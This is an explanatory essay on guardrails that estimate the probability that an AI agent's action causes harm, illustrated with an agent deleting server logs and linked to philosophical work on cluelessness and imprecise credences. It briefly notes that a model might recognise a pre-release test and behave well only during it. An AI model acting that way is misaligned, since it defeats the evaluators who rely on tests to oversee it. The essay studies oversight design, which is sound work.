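# Long-run consequences, cluelessness and the probability that an AI's action causes harm

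## Asking an AI how likely an action is to cause harm

An AI agent is a program that carries out a task by taking actions on its own, such as running commands, editing files, sending messages or spending money. A guardrail checks each action before it goes through. It sends a harm query to an AI predictor, which estimates the probability of a harmful event H given the context and the action. The guardrail then compares the estimate with a threshold that people have set in advance to determine whether the action runs. This scheme leaves open which effects the estimate should cover, since every action has consequences that continue long after anyone has stopped watching.

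Simple guardrails already exist. *OSGuard* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate a computer through its screen, includes a guardrail that takes in the user's instruction, the current state of the interface and the proposed action, and labels the action allowed, unrelated or unsafe. If the action is unrelated or unsafe, it does not run, and the agent gets a short explanation and proposes something else from the same state. This guardrail does not assign probabilities. In *CORA* (2026), which deals with agents that operate mobile phones, a component named the Guardian gives each proposed action a risk score s between 0 and 1. The action runs only if s ≤ τ, where τ is a calibrated threshold, and otherwise the system abstains. *CORA* aims to keep low the rate at which harmful steps get through. This rate is the average of ℓ × 1[s ≤ τ], where ℓ is 1 for a harmful step and 0 for a harmless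 one, and 1[s ≤ τ] is 1 if the step runs and 0 if it does not.

Developers also test models before release, but the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio points out in *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail* (2024) that these tests are spot checks. They can reveal problems, but a model that passes may still cause harm because conditions in real use differ from those in the test, an attacker tries something the testers never thought of, or the model recognised the test and behaved well only during it. A guardrail instead assesses each case in the context where it comes up.

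### An agent deletes some log files

An agent that looks after a company's servers might find a disk nearly full and propose deleting old log files, which record who did what and when on a computer.

When an AI agent deletes files from a company's disk, the immediate effect is free space. A delayed effect is that next year's audit cannot trace a fraud, because the files held the only record of who changed a supplier's bank details. Someone who knew the company could foresee that, but nobody could foresee some of the other effects. An administrator who would have stayed late to clear the disk leaves on time instead, catches an earlier train and holds up a stranger at the ticket barrier for a few seconds. Small changes in people's timing alter who meets whom and when couples conceive, and therefore who is born. A century later, the world contains people who would otherwise never have existed.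 Some of them do terrible things and some prevent terrible things, and nobody can say today whether the harm done will outweigh the harm prevented (philosophers call this predicament cluelessness).

Should the guardrail let the deletion through? That depends first on what kind of predictor it consults.

### The Scientist AI

The idea of building a predictor specifically to estimate the probability of harm comes mainly from Bengio. *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds* (2024) starts from the danger of an AI that is confidently wrong about harm. Several explanations often fit the same data equally well, and ordinary training tends to settle on one and ignore the rest. If that explanation fails to predict the harm an action would cause, the AI will classify the action as safe. Bengio proposes keeping every plausible explanation and rejecting an action if any of them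 predicts major harm.

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) turned this into a research plan in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. They argue that an AI poses the dangers of an agent only if it has intelligence, some ability to act on the world, and goals. The Scientist AI would have intelligence but no goals, and almost no ability to act, because it outputs only probabilities. *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), a release from LawZero, the nonprofit where Bengio is scientific director, describes two design choices meant to ensure this. The training data distinguish "someone claimed X" from "X is true", so that the system learns to explain human writing without adopting human aims. Training also never rewards the predictor for the effects of its answers on the world. *AI Safety*, an outside account from 2026, describes an external scaffold that receives the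 goal, draws up a plan and proposes actions, while the predictor checks the consequential ones before they run.

This work is unfinished. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives a formal safety argument, but it states only requirements, not a completed algorithm, for the step that relabels the training data. LawZero lists guardrails among the uses it expects as the work proceeds. The formal argument covers only the risk that the predictor itself picks up hidden goals. Bengio and colleagues write that their theorems do not settle whether the data hold enough information for an honest predictor to recognise the relevant hazards. For the log files, most of the problem is whether they hold that information.

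Such a predictor would calculate a probability from its world model, a collection of weighted theories about how things work. The prior is a theory's weight before any data come in. In the 2025 plan, the prior favours short theories. Each extra bit needed to write a theory down halves its weight, so ten extra bits cut it by a factor of 1,024. The posterior is the weight after the data. To calculate it, we multiply the prior by the probability that the theory gave to the data, then rescale so that all the weights add up to one. The predictor's answer to a question is the average of the theories' answers, weighted by their posteriors.

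Suppose, with invented numbers, that there are only two theories about the company to consider. On theory A, which starts with a weight of 0.75, a nightly job copies the logs to a second server. On theory B, which starts with a weight of 0.25, the full disk holds the only copy. If the agent deletes the files, the probability that next year's audit fails to trace a fraud is 0.001 on A and 0.06 on B. The weighted average is 0.75 × 0.001 + 0.25 × 0.06, or about 0.016. This is below a threshold of 0.02, so the deletion goes ahead.

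Suppose we also learn that the second server received no data last night. This has probability 0.1 under A, where the copying job sometimes fails, and 0.6 under B. Multiplying by the prior weights gives 0.075 for A and 0.15 for B, so the posterior weights are one third and two thirds. The new evidence raises the estimate to about 0.04, and the guardrail blocks the deletion, even though the files themselves haven't changed.

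A more cautious way to use the posterior than averaging would have blocked the deletion from the start, because theory B was plausible all along and put the probability of harm at 0.06. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) describes a committee in which one member has the correct theory but nobody knows which. Averaging amounts to a vote, in which the correct member may be outnumbered. The cautious rule uses the highest probability of harm that any member predicts, which the true probability cannot exceed. The paper shows when a version of this bound holds for theories of unequal plausibility.

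### What a harm query has to fix

"The probability that deleting the logs causes harm" has no definite value until someone specifies the event H, the horizon (how far into the future effects count), the baseline for comparison, and whose information the probability reflects. The worked example implicitly specified all four.

The event comes first because a probability needs a statement that is either true or false. Bengio and colleagues give "It rains in Montreal on January 1st, 2030" as a statement that qualifies and "Red is the best color" as one that does not. "The deletion is harmful" is too close to the statement about red. "Next year's audit fails to trace a fraud" is much better, though it leaves out the customers whose complaints the logs might have settled. In the 2026 paper, the system's designers choose H and can write it in ordinary language. The paper's examples include severe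 mental-health harm to some number of initially healthy chatbot users and the loss of people's ability to inspect, retrain or shut down the system. The paper calls the choice of H a very difficult normative question and does not try to answer it.

Ordinary language is also ambiguous, so in the 2025 plan the guardrail estimates the probability that an action violates at least one plausible reading of a safety rule. It rejects the action if that probability is above the threshold. For example, if "do not destroy business records" might cover server logs, that possibility counts against deleting them. This helps with vague words, but the designers still have to decide which harms to name.

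The answer also depends on the time horizon. The audit is next year, so a query that looks one week ahead correctly returns zero for the failed audit. Published guardrails differ considerably in how they treat the horizon. *CORA* counts harm step by step. In the 2025 plan, Bengio and colleagues want the predictor to assess whether an action could plausibly cause harm in the short term or the long term, but they don't specify when the long term ends. The description of an event can include a date, as the statement about rain in Montreal does, but the 2026 paper's examples of harmful events don't.

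Even in a simple game, the probability of harm depends heavily on whether it is estimated for one step or for the whole game. In 2024, Bengio and colleagues tested guardrails on a simulated game in which an agent repeatedly chooses among ten options, and an explosion ends the game if a payoff is too high. Each guardrail assesses only the next step, but a game can last 25 steps. They note that if every action had a 0.1 probability of harm, the probability of an explosion at some point in the game would be 1 − 0.9²⁵, or about 0.93. With a threshold of 0.2, every step would be allowed even though the game as a whole would be rejected.

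The baseline, which is the probability of harm if the agent abstains, is easier to overlook. The 0.04 for the log files is an absolute harm probability, meaning the probability that the audit fails if the agent deletes them. But a company that keeps a single copy of its logs may well keep poor records elsewhere, so the audit could fail even if the agent leaves the logs alone. Suppose the probability of that is 0.03. The excess harm, meaning the probability of H with the action minus its probability with abstention, is then only 0.01. With the threshold still at 0.02, a guardrail that uses the absolute probability blocks the deletion, while one that uses the excess allows it.

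The 2026 paper takes the second approach, expressing the difference in log-odds, so it counts only the harm that the system adds. That seems right for a predictor deciding whether to release an answer, where staying silent is usually the careful choice. Bengio and colleagues say that they assume this, and that a setting where abstention carries its own risk needs separate analysis. The server may well be such a setting, because if the agent does nothing, the disk fills up and the payroll database that shares it may stop.

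The probability of harm depends on whose information it reflects. In their simulated game, Bengio and colleagues included a "cheating guardrail", which calculated the probability of harm from the true theory of the game. They could build it only because they had written the game. The other guardrails had to use a posterior based on the payoffs seen so far. The 2026 paper makes the same distinction for the real world, between the unknown process that generates events and the posterior, which covers "what can be reasonably anticipated given all the available information".

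A predictor's estimate can be far from the probability under the true process even if no one has made a mistake. If a fraud is already under way and the files about to be deleted hold its only trace, the true probability of a failed audit may be close to one. A predictor that has seen none of this can return 0.04 and still be well calibrated, in the sense that about four in a hundred such cases end badly. A trained network adds a further gap because it only approximates the posterior, which can itself be misleading if the data are thin or the prior is bad. The estimate also will not reflect an upcoming audit if the scaffold leaves it out of the context.

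A complete query about the log files might therefore read: "Given the predictor's training data and the server's records as of today, how much more probable is it that next year's audit fails to trace a fraud if the agent deletes these files than if it leaves them alone?" The question is reasonable, and an experienced auditor could try to answer it. It does not cover the stranger at the ticket barrier or everyone whose existence depends on that delay.

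Whether the silence is a defect depends on three questions. The first is whether a probability still means anything when the event is broad and the horizon has no end. A predictor can learn from past audits how likely an audit is to fail. It can also give a probability that "at some point in the future, more people die violently than would have died otherwise", but it is far from obvious what would make that probability right or wrong. The second question is where the horizon should lie, if it has to stop somewhere. A day is too short to include the audit, but a century is long enough to include the births. The third is whether a guardrail should count only the effects that someone could foresee, or only those in the near term.

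People often confuse those last two limits, but they exclude different things. A thirty-day horizon excludes the failed audit, which is foreseeable but a year away. A foreseeability rule keeps the audit but excludes the delay at the ticket barrier, which happens the same evening but which no one could have foreseen.

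## Arguments that nobody can foresee the long run

Leaving unforeseeable effects out of a harm estimate would make little difference if those effects were small. The philosopher G. E. Moore suggested in *Principia Ethica* (1903) that they might be, because events depend more and more over time on circumstances that would have been the same whatever a person had done, so the effects of any one act shrink to trifling changes spread over a wide area. Moore offered this cautiously, as something people would need to establish before their judgements of right and wrong could even count as probable. Seventy years later, J. J. C. Smart simply asserted that remote consequences "rapidly approximate to zero like the furthermost ripples on a pond".

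Hilary Greaves, in *Cluelessness* (2016), explains what is wrong with the pond analogy. If she stops on her way home to help an old lady across the road, she changes who is born, just as the delay at the ticket barrier does, because a few seconds are enough to change which sperm reaches an egg. The resulting child will do many things in life that the other child would not have done, including having children. The number of people whose existence traces back to the crossing grows with each generation, and the difference between two lives is usually larger than the good of helping someone across a road once. Philosophers call such acts identity-affecting.

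### Lenman's objection to consequentialism

James Lenman uses these acts in *Consequentialism and Cluelessness* (2000) to argue against consequentialism, the view that whether an act is right depends entirely on its consequences. He imagines a bandit named Richard in southern Germany, a century before the birth of Jesus, who has killed everyone in a village except a pregnant woman, Angie. Richard spares her on a whim. She is an ancestor of Adolf Hitler, so Richard's decision led to the deaths of the millions Hitler killed.

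Angie is less unusual than she seems. A person has two parents, four grandparents and so on, which makes 2¹⁰⁰ places in the family tree a hundred generations back. Far fewer people than that were alive, so the same people must each fill many places. Derek Shiller points out in *Chance and the dissipation of our acts' effects* (2021) that most people of Angie's time who have any twentieth-century descendants were ancestors of Hitler.

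MIT OpenCourseWare's *Notes on Lenman, “Consequentialism and Cluelessness”* (2009), a handout from an ethics course, sets out the argument premise by premise. Slightly condensed, it runs:

1. Identity-affecting acts normally have enormous effects that nobody can trace.
2. Many of the most important acts plainly affect who exists, and a great many trivial acts do so indirectly.
3. So the foreseeable consequences of all these acts are a tiny part of their actual consequences.
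4. According to consequentialism, the right act is the one with the best actual consequences.
5. So if consequentialism is true, people can hardly ever tell whether such an act is right.
6. Hitler's starting the Holocaust was an identity-affecting act, and people can tell that it was wrong.
7. So consequentialism is false.

The claims about how effects spread would be as much a problem for estimating harm as for judging right and wrong. The conclusion also requires that rightness depend on *actual* consequences, which many consequentialists would not accept. They can say instead, as Greaves does, that the right act is the one with the highest expected value, which is the sum of the values of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. She also notes that the difficulty affects more than consequentialism, since any plausible moral theory gives consequences some weight.

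### Effects that cancel in expectation

Greaves accepts that nobody can tell which of two acts will in fact turn out better. The good and bad surprises are unlikely to balance out closely enough for the foreseeable effects to decide the outcome. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an act does one unit of foreseeable good and also sets off 10,000 independent surprises, each as likely to add a unit of good as to take one away. By the theory of random walks, the sum of n such steps is on average about √(2n/π) away from zero, which here is 80 units. One unit of foreseeable good is so small by comparison that the act turns out better than its alternative only about 50.4% of the time.

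The act's expected value, however, is just the one unit that anyone could foresee, because each of the ten thousand surprises contributes 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−1) = 0.

The argument depends on the 0.5, which is justified by the principle of indifference. Under this principle, a rational person gives mutually exclusive possibilities equal credence if the evidence favours none of them over the others. For every story in which deleting the log files leads, through an earlier train and a chance meeting, to a murderous dictator in the next century, there is an equally plausible story in which leaving the files alone leads to one. The two stories deserve equal credence, so the possibility of a dictator doesn't affect the comparison between deleting the files and leaving them alone. Greaves calls this simple cluelessness.

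Lenman, like many philosophers, rejects the principle of indifference because it can give contradictory answers. Someone who knows only that a book's cover is a single colour might divide the possibilities into red and not red, and so give red a credence of 1/2. Or they might list ten colours and give red a credence of 1/10. Greaves concedes that the unrestricted principle is false. But she argues that some restricted version must be true, even if nobody has stated it, because medical statisticians rely on one whenever they start from a "flat" prior that favours no hypothesis.

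This reply seems right in the dictator case, because the two possibilities mirror each other and there is no obvious rival way to divide them. It would also be odd to give up indifference altogether, because we would then have no objection to a person who is 90% sure, for no reason, that deletion is the option that brings the dictator.

The result has two limits. First, Greaves counts an effect as "foreseeable" if the evidence makes it more likely on one option than on the other, even if it remains unlikely. A failed audit with a probability of 0.04 is therefore foreseeable and does not cancel. Second, the cancelling sets possible benefits against possible harms, so it does not help under a rule that counts the harms an act causes but gives no credit for those it prevents.

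### Effects that do not cancel

The indifference argument fails when there are specific reasons to expect an act's long-run effects to be better than its alternative's, specific reasons to expect them to be worse, and no clear way to weigh the two. This situation is called complex cluelessness. Greaves's main example is a donation to the Against Malaria Foundation, which hands out insecticide-treated bednets. Charity evaluators count the young children the nets save, but not the effects of the resulting change in population, which could easily matter more. There are serious arguments that a larger population would be good and serious arguments that it would be bad.

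In slides for a talk on the same subject, Greaves supposes that $3,000 saves one child, which buys about 60 quality-adjusted life-years, or QALYs (one QALY is a year of life in full health). To see the problem in numbers, suppose that the knock-on effects of the larger population are worth 300 QALYs if the world has room for more people, and cost 300 if it doesn't. The 300 is invented. If q is the probability that there is room, the expected value of the donation is

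60 + 300q − 300(1 − q) = 600q − 240,

which is positive only if q is above 0.4. One careful reader of the literature on population might settle on 0.6, which makes the donation worth 120 QALYs. Another might settle on 0.3, which makes it worth minus 60.

Setting q at 0.5 would give 60, as if the population effects didn't exist. The effects would cancel as they do in the dictator case, but nothing supports choosing 0.5 here. The arguments that the world has too many people and that it has too few are not symmetrical. They rest on different facts, and a new study of crop yields or birth rates could change the strength of one without affecting the other. Greaves thinks no plausible principle requires equal credence whenever the arguments on a question are inconclusive, and explores describing such a state of mind with a set of probabilities instead of a single number.

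She is less sure how much this matters. Choosing a degree course or deciding whether to give up caffeine involves the same clash of reasons, and most people make such choices without despair. Either would-be donors worry too much, or something other than the clash explains their discomfort.

Lok Lam Yim (2019), in *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited*, argues that the distinction between simple and complex cases collapses. The old lady in the earlier example may tell her grandchildren about the kind stranger, and children who hear such stories may grow up more charitable and more inclined to give to causes like bednets. There is no equally plausible way for the kind act to make them meaner, so the supposedly simple case contains a complex one.

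This could matter, given the figures above. Suppose the help raises by 0.001 the probability that some grandchild one day pays to save a child's life. The population effects of that gift, at 300 QALYs in either direction, are then worth up to 0.3 QALYs, or about 110 days of healthy life, which is more than anybody gains from an escorted crossing.

Yim seems to be right that very few acts have only simple effects, but one can still sort the effects. Deleting the log files changes who is born, and the mirror-image argument works for that effect. It doesn't work for another effect the deletion may have, which is to get the staff used to agents discarding records without asking.

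### Do effects fade in a chancy world?

Lenman and Greaves both compare the single future that would follow one act with the single future that would follow another. Lenman sets chance aside, and Greaves assumes determinism, the view that the present state of the world and the laws of nature fix everything that follows. Shiller asks what happens if some events are genuinely random. Each act could then lead to any of an enormous number of futures, and the question becomes how much the possible futures of one act differ from those of another.

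His measure is the *probability shift*. For each outcome in a list of mutually exclusive outcomes, he takes the absolute difference between the probabilities that two acts give it. He then adds up these differences and halves the total. Tossing a coin so that it lands heads 60% of the time, rather than 50%, produces a shift of 0.1. If buying a certain brand of cereal shifted the probability of a genocide in the next century by 0.02, the purchase would have massive effects, but it would not if the shift were only 10⁻²⁰.

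Shiller argues that an ordinary act usually has a negligible effect on the probabilities of the things people care about. Large random samples from the same population closely resemble one another. The futures that an ordinary act leaves open are, in effect, a very large random sample of all the futures that were possible before it, and so are the futures that the alternative leaves open. Each set should therefore contain almost the same proportion of genocides, democracies and golden ages. Similarly, if someone puts the three of diamonds on top of a deck and then shuffles fairly, the chance of drawing any given card does not change. On this view, Richard's mercy made Hitler possible but hardly changed the probability that the twentieth century would produce somebody like him.

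To show that the samples are large enough, Shiller estimates that the total well-being of all future people could take about 10³¹ different values. A deck of cards has about 10⁶⁷ possible orders. If each order leads to a different future, one fair shuffle yields some 10³⁶ futures for each value. In a random sample of that size, the share of any category would typically be off by something like one part in 10¹⁸. Describing societies in detail takes many more categories than total well-being alone, but with one fifty-fifty event per person per month, the possible futures would far outnumber those categories too after about four years.

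But a sample that isn't random can mislead however large it is. A poll of a billion people is still unreliable if they all read the same newspaper. Shiller argues for randomness on the grounds that an act influences the far future only through a long chain of other events, each with as much power to change history as the act itself had. He illustrates this with two coins, one that lands heads 98% of the time and one that lands tails 98% of the time. Someone starts tossing one coin and switches to the other whenever a toss lands on the coin's less likely side.

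The probability that toss number n goes the way the first coin leaned is (1 + 0.96ⁿ)/2, which is about 0.508 for the hundredth toss. Shiller says the shift between starting with one coin and starting with the other is less than 0.01 by then. By his own definition it is 0.96¹⁰⁰, or about 0.017, and it takes 113 tosses to fall below 0.01. This error doesn't undermine his argument, because the shift still shrinks by 4% with every toss. But the shift takes time to fade, and at the tenth toss it is still 0.66.

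A bigger worry is the assumption that nothing along the way is irreversible. Suppose that before each toss there is a 1% chance that the coin in hand becomes permanent. The shift then levels off at about 0.19 and stays there, so even a small chance of lock-in at each step permanently preserves a good part of the original difference. Shiller grants that some special acts have lasting effects, but thinks that routine ones almost never do, because nobody can foresee such effects and hindsight seldom reveals them. That is believable for the stranger at the ticket barrier, but much less so for the release of an engineered virus. Deleting the only copy of a file is also irreversible, at least for anyone who will need it.

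The argument also assumes that the laws of nature involve real chance, and Shiller admits that nobody knows whether they do. Alan Hájek (2024), in *Consequentialism, Cluelessness, Clumsiness, and Counterfactuals*, gives some reason to think that this assumption matters less than one would expect. Suppose someone helps an old lady when they could have gone to the pub. If the world is chancy, there is no truth about which sperm would have fertilised which egg had they gone to the pub. If the world is deterministic, "going to the pub" is still too vague to fix a history, because arriving a millisecond later might lead to different people being born. Either way, many different histories could have followed from an act that nobody performed.

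This is worse than ignorance for the consequentialist whom Lenman attacks, because there may be no fact to know. A harm query avoids this problem because it compares two probabilities, and neither requires a single definite history. Hájek himself lists a move to probabilities as one possible solution.

### Sensitive and insensitive causes

Simon Friederich's *Causation, Cluelessness, and the Long Term* (2025) examines how acts bring about their unforeseeable effects, using a distinction from the philosophers David Lewis and James Woodward. A causal link is *insensitive* if it would still hold in quite different circumstances. Pressing a switch lights the lamp whatever the weather and whoever is in the room, and smoking causes cancer in people with very different genes and histories. A link is *sensitive* if small changes would break it. Suppose that Greaves's good deed holds up traffic, two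 people meet as a result, and thirty years later their son Max is alive. Max would never have existed if she had walked on, but his existence also depended on countless other things that other people did that day.

Friederich concludes that it is arbitrary to call the good deed "the" cause of Max, and that holding people responsible for such effects would give them hopelessly many responsibilities. Simple cluelessness typically concerns sensitive effects, so it has no great moral importance. People can have reasons to expect an effect only if it comes about in some regular way, so complex cluelessness typically concerns fairly insensitive effects. MIT OpenCourseWare's handout lists a similar reply to Lenman, that in everyday speech people often treat a coincidence or another person's free choice as breaking the causal chain between an act and later events.

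Friederich also relaxes the definition of simple cluelessness. Helping the old lady changes the probabilities of some remote effects, such as falling in love with her son, so it is too strict to require that all these probabilities be exactly equal whether or not one helps. He requires only that there be no reason to expect one option's unforeseeable effects to be substantially better than the other's. This answers part of Yim's objection, but Yim's concern about the grandchildren was that their gifts might matter a lot.

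The distinction does its best work on the malaria donation, where Friederich separates three worries that tend to run together:

- Saving lives in poor countries might in general lead to ecological collapse. Writers predicted this in the 1940s and 1960s, and since then life expectancy has risen and child mortality has fallen without a catastrophe on the scale they expected.
- Bednets might do harm in the places that receive them. The charity evaluator GiveWell looked into insecticide resistance, damage to local net sellers, unequal treatment within communities and the loss of skilled workers from other jobs. It concluded that none of these was likely to outweigh the benefits.
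- One particular net might save a child who grows up to be a brutal military leader. No study could settle this, and Friederich sets it aside as simple cluelessness.

It is more doubtful that sensitivity is what excuses people from considering an effect. One of Friederich's own examples counts against this idea. Alice must catch a boat, comes to a fork in the road, and has no idea which way the harbour lies. The link between her choice and whether she catches the boat is insensitive, yet her cluelessness is simple. Conversely, a ticket inspector might know that a three-second delay will make a particular surgeon miss the last train to an operation. That link is very sensitive, but it would be outrageous for the inspector to ignore it. In both cases, whether the person is excused depends on the evidence they have. Sensitivity matters because evidence about sensitive links is usually unavailable,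 while insensitive links appear repeatedly in the records from which a predictor learns.

Concentrating on acts that aim at the far future, which Friederich takes to be Greaves's later advice, does not help either. Such acts must also work through regular causes, and several of these usually operate at once. Cutting nuclear stockpiles removes weapons, but it can also weaken the threat of retaliation and make a first strike more tempting. People can check a bednet charity's record for side effects, but there is far less to check for an intervention meant to prevent a nuclear war.

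### Whether ignorance makes consequences irrelevant

In *Clues for Consequentialists* (2014), Joanna Burch-Brown replies to Lenman with a statistical argument. The effects of a single act may be unknowable, but some patterns of action tend to have better consequences than others, so people can still recommend strategies. A doctor can know a great deal about the effects of smoking without knowing what one cigarette will do to one patient. A predictor that learns from past audits would handle the log files in the same way. But this approach requires outcomes that somebody has observed, and nobody has a comparable sample of outcomes over centuries.

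Richard Yetter Chappell (2023), in *The cluelessness objection*, a chapter on utilitarianism.net, questions a different part of Lenman's case, the idea that a moral theory must be wrong if people can't follow it. Suppose you have to pull a lever left or right and know only that the fate of the world depends on which way you pull it, so you have no guidance. It would be very strange to infer that the fate of the world doesn't matter. Joe Slater (2026) suggests that consequentialists could accept widespread ignorance about which acts are right and still hold that their theory is true, although he doubts that many people will find this satisfying.

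This reply shows that "it doesn't count" doesn't follow from "nobody can know", but it doesn't help the person at the lever decide. Chappell adds that in everyday choices, unknown effects give no reason for or against an act, so the known reasons settle the matter and saving a child still has an expected value of one life saved. This agrees with Greaves where the unknown effects are symmetrical. When there are real reasons on both sides, the effects do bear on the choice, and Chappell (2026) grants in *Why I favor fallibilism over cluelessness* that weighing them becomes a judgement call.

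Anthony DiGiovanni (2026), in *Cluelessness*, defends a newer argument from unawareness, the fact that people have not thought of many possible outcomes. Chappell replies in his 2026 essay that finding a question very hard is different from knowing that nobody could ever form a reasonable view of it. He also proposes that an act's visible value positively predicts its invisible long-run value, so most things that look good in the short run, such as saving lives, are more likely than not to do good later as well, and nuclear war is more likely to be bad for the far future than good.

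If this were true, guardrails that block foreseeable harm would tend to prevent unforeseeable harm too. Chappell offers the claim as common sense, without data. A commenter on the essay fairly objects to relying on common sense here. People's judgement that jumping off a cliff is fatal deserves trust because those who judged otherwise died, whereas nothing has ever corrected anyone's judgement about the total effects of a nuclear war until the end of time.

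### The three effects of deleting the log files

The freed disk space still counts under all of these arguments. If Lenman is right about how effects spread, it is a tiny share of what the deletion will actually cause. He treats that as a reason to give up consequentialism, but it is not a reason to ignore a full disk.

These arguments don't stop us from foreseeing the failed audit either, even though it is a year away. The evidence makes it more likely if the agent deletes the files, so on Greaves's account it doesn't cancel out. Friederich would class the link as insensitive, because without the only record of who changed the bank details, investigators will struggle whatever else happens that year. Burch-Brown's point applies directly, since auditors have seen many companies lose their records. Shiller's argument gives no reason to expect the effect to fade by then, because the causal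 chain is short and the files stay deleted. Yim's objection starts to matter only after the audit, when an untraced fraud might ruin the company or frighten the whole industry into keeping better records.

The births are different. On Lenman's view, they and their consequences dominate what actually happens, and no one can trace them. Greaves would give equal credence to a dictator being born under either option, so the excess harm is zero. If Shiller is right, the true probabilities are also almost equal, at least for an event as general as "a dictator starts a major war". They would not be equal for the existence of one named individual. Friederich would say that the agent bears no responsibility for the births or their consequences. Chappell would insist that whether the war happens matters enormously, but could still agree that this gives the guardrail no reason to prefer either option.

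That leaves the effects Yim points out, such as a growing habit of letting agents throw records away. The habit might hide frauds for decades, but it might also protect customers, since thieves cannot steal data that no longer exists. Both effects would arise in regular ways, so Friederich's argument doesn't justify ignoring them. Habits can also become permanent, which corresponds to the case where the later state of Shiller's coins still depends on how they started. A predictor would have to put a number on these effects, and the principle of indifference does not supply one.

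## Arguments over whether the far future has a probability at all

A trained predictor returns a number for any question about harm, because its output format allows nothing else. If asked how likely it is that deleting log files will contribute to a war in the 2300s, it gives a probability between 0 and 1, just as it does when asked how likely the deletion is to affect next year's audit. But people can test the audit prediction in ways that don't work for the war prediction.

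### What would make the number meaningful

The most direct test of a predictor is whether its probabilities match the results of real audits. Telling a true rate of 0.04 from one of 0.05 takes roughly 1,500 audits, which a large insurer might collect in a few years. Results for the 2300s won't be available until then, and even then they will come from only one history. Testing the predictor on questions that resolve within a year helps only if its skill carries over to questions three centuries out, and the test can't establish that it does.

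Anyone can check today whether a predictor's probabilities are coherent. The probabilities of a war and of no war must add up to 1, and a war before 2400 can't be less likely than a war before 2350. A predictor that breaks these rules has given at least one wrong answer. But very different answers can pass this check, since 0.1 for war and 0.9 for no war are as coherent as 0.6 and 0.4.

A meaningful answer should also stay roughly the same when someone rewords the question or starts from a different reasonable prior. Data normally make the choice of prior matter less. Suppose the server's records are 1,000 times as probable if a copy of the logs exists elsewhere as they are if no copy exists. A person who began at 3 to 1 in favour of a copy existing ends up with a credence of 0.9997 that it does, and a person who began at 3 to 1 against ends up at 0.997.

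Two theories might disagree about what a growing habit of discarding records does over a century. One puts the probability of serious harm at 0.08 and the other at 0.01, but both fit everything observed so far equally well, so the data don't change their relative weights. Under the Scientist AI's prior, which halves a theory's weight for each extra bit, those weights depend partly on the formal language used to write the theories down. If a change of language makes one theory three bits longer relative to the other, even odds become 8 to 1. The estimated probability of harm then moves from 0.045 to 0.072 if the 0.01 theory got longer, or to 0.018 if the 0.08 theory did. With a threshold of 0.05, the choice of language could decide whether the agent may act.

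### Sets of probabilities

A predictor could report a range of probabilities instead of a single one. An imprecise credence represents a belief by a set of probability functions. Each function is a complete and coherent assignment of probabilities, and the set contains all those that the evidence leaves reasonable. In *Maximal cluelessness*, Mogensen (2019) argues that imprecise credences suit the long-run effects of most actions, because a single precise distribution would radically understate how uncertain people are about them.

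A simple argument for such sets compares two coins. Someone who knows that a coin is fair gives heads a credence of 0.5. Someone who knows nothing about a second coin's bias may also say 0.5, but for a different reason, and the number alone doesn't show the difference. The philosopher James Joyce, a leading defender of imprecise credences, holds that when evidence is unspecific, beliefs should be equally unspecific.

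People's choices seem to reflect this. In 1961, Daniel Ellsberg described an urn with 90 balls, of which 30 are red and the other 60 are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet $100 on red than on black. Many of the same people would rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". No single probability function supports both preferences, since the first requires red to be more probable than black and the second requires the opposite. If we instead let the probability of black range from 0 to 2/3, we can explain both preferences as avoiding bets with unknown odds. Whether avoiding such bets is rational is disputed.

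### The case for a single number

Defenders of sharp credences reply that the two coins differ in how credences about them respond to evidence. After ten heads in a row, the credence that the fair coin will land heads next is still 0.5. For the unknown coin, someone who started with a flat prior over all possible biases now has a credence of 11/12 in heads. So someone with sharp credences can represent ignorance. But the flat prior is a choice, and such choices can conflict, as they did for the colour of the book cover.

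Adam Elga's argument in *Subjective Probabilities Should Be Sharp* (2010) is about how to act. Someone offers you two bets, one right after the other, and you know both are coming. Bet A pays $15 if some proposition is false and costs $10 if it is true. Bet B pays $15 if it is true and costs $10 if it is false. Taking both guarantees a gain of $5, so it would be foolish to refuse both.

If your credence in the proposition is h, the expected value in dollars is 15 − 25h for bet A and 25h − 10 for bet B. Bet A's is positive when h is below 0.6 and bet B's when h is above 0.4, so a person with a sharp credence who cares only about expected money always takes at least one. If you instead have a set of credences running from 0.1 to 0.8, bet A's expected value ranges from −$5 to $12.50 and bet B's from −$7.50 to $10. If you may refuse a bet whenever its expected value is negative on some credence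 in the set, you may refuse each in turn and end up with nothing.

Roger White's *Evidential Symmetry and Mushy Credence* (2010) gives another argument against representing ignorance with a set of probabilities. In White's example, you have no idea whether a proposition p is true. A friend who knows takes a fair coin, paints over both faces, and writes "p" on one and "not p" on the other, putting the true statement on the heads side. The coin is tossed and lands with "p" showing, so it landed heads if and only if p is true. Any probability you gave to p beforehand is now also a probability for heads. If your probabilities for p ranged from 0 to 1, your credence in heads has gone from exactly 0.5 to that entire range because you looked at a coin you knew to be fair. White finds this absurd. Joyce replies that you have learned something, because you now know that this toss landed heads only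 if p is true, and you know nothing about whether p is true.

Neither argument seems decisive. White's case is strange but not very damaging. Elga's argument shows that a rule for single choices can go wrong over a series of choices, but a person could fix that by planning the whole series, without making any belief more precise.

The more practical problem is that nobody has a rule for how wide the set should be. White formulated a candidate rule, which requires the set to cover every objective chance that the evidence leaves open. Joyce refuted it with the example of a coin drawn at random from an urn. For every coin biased towards grey, the urn holds another equally biased towards black. The drawn coin could have any bias, yet the credence that it lands grey should plainly be 0.5. Mogensen notes that Joyce did not propose a specific replacement.

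### The maximality rule

With a set of probability functions, each option has a set of expected values, so "choose the highest expected value" is no longer enough to decide between options. Under the maximality rule, one option is better than another only if it has the higher expected value on every probability function in the set. An option is permissible unless some single alternative is better than it. When the functions disagree about two options, neither is better, but they aren't exactly equal either. Mogensen likes the rule mainly because it doesn't add a preference that isn't based on the agent's beliefs.

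Maximality can be very permissive. Suppose a doctor has three drugs for an outbreak. One saves ten patients if the disease is viral, another saves ten if it is bacterial, and a weak general drug saves four in either case. The doctor's credence in "viral" covers the whole range from 0 to 1. The general drug is never the best, because at every probability one of the specific drugs is expected to save at least five patients. But neither specific drug beats it at every probability, so maximality allows it.

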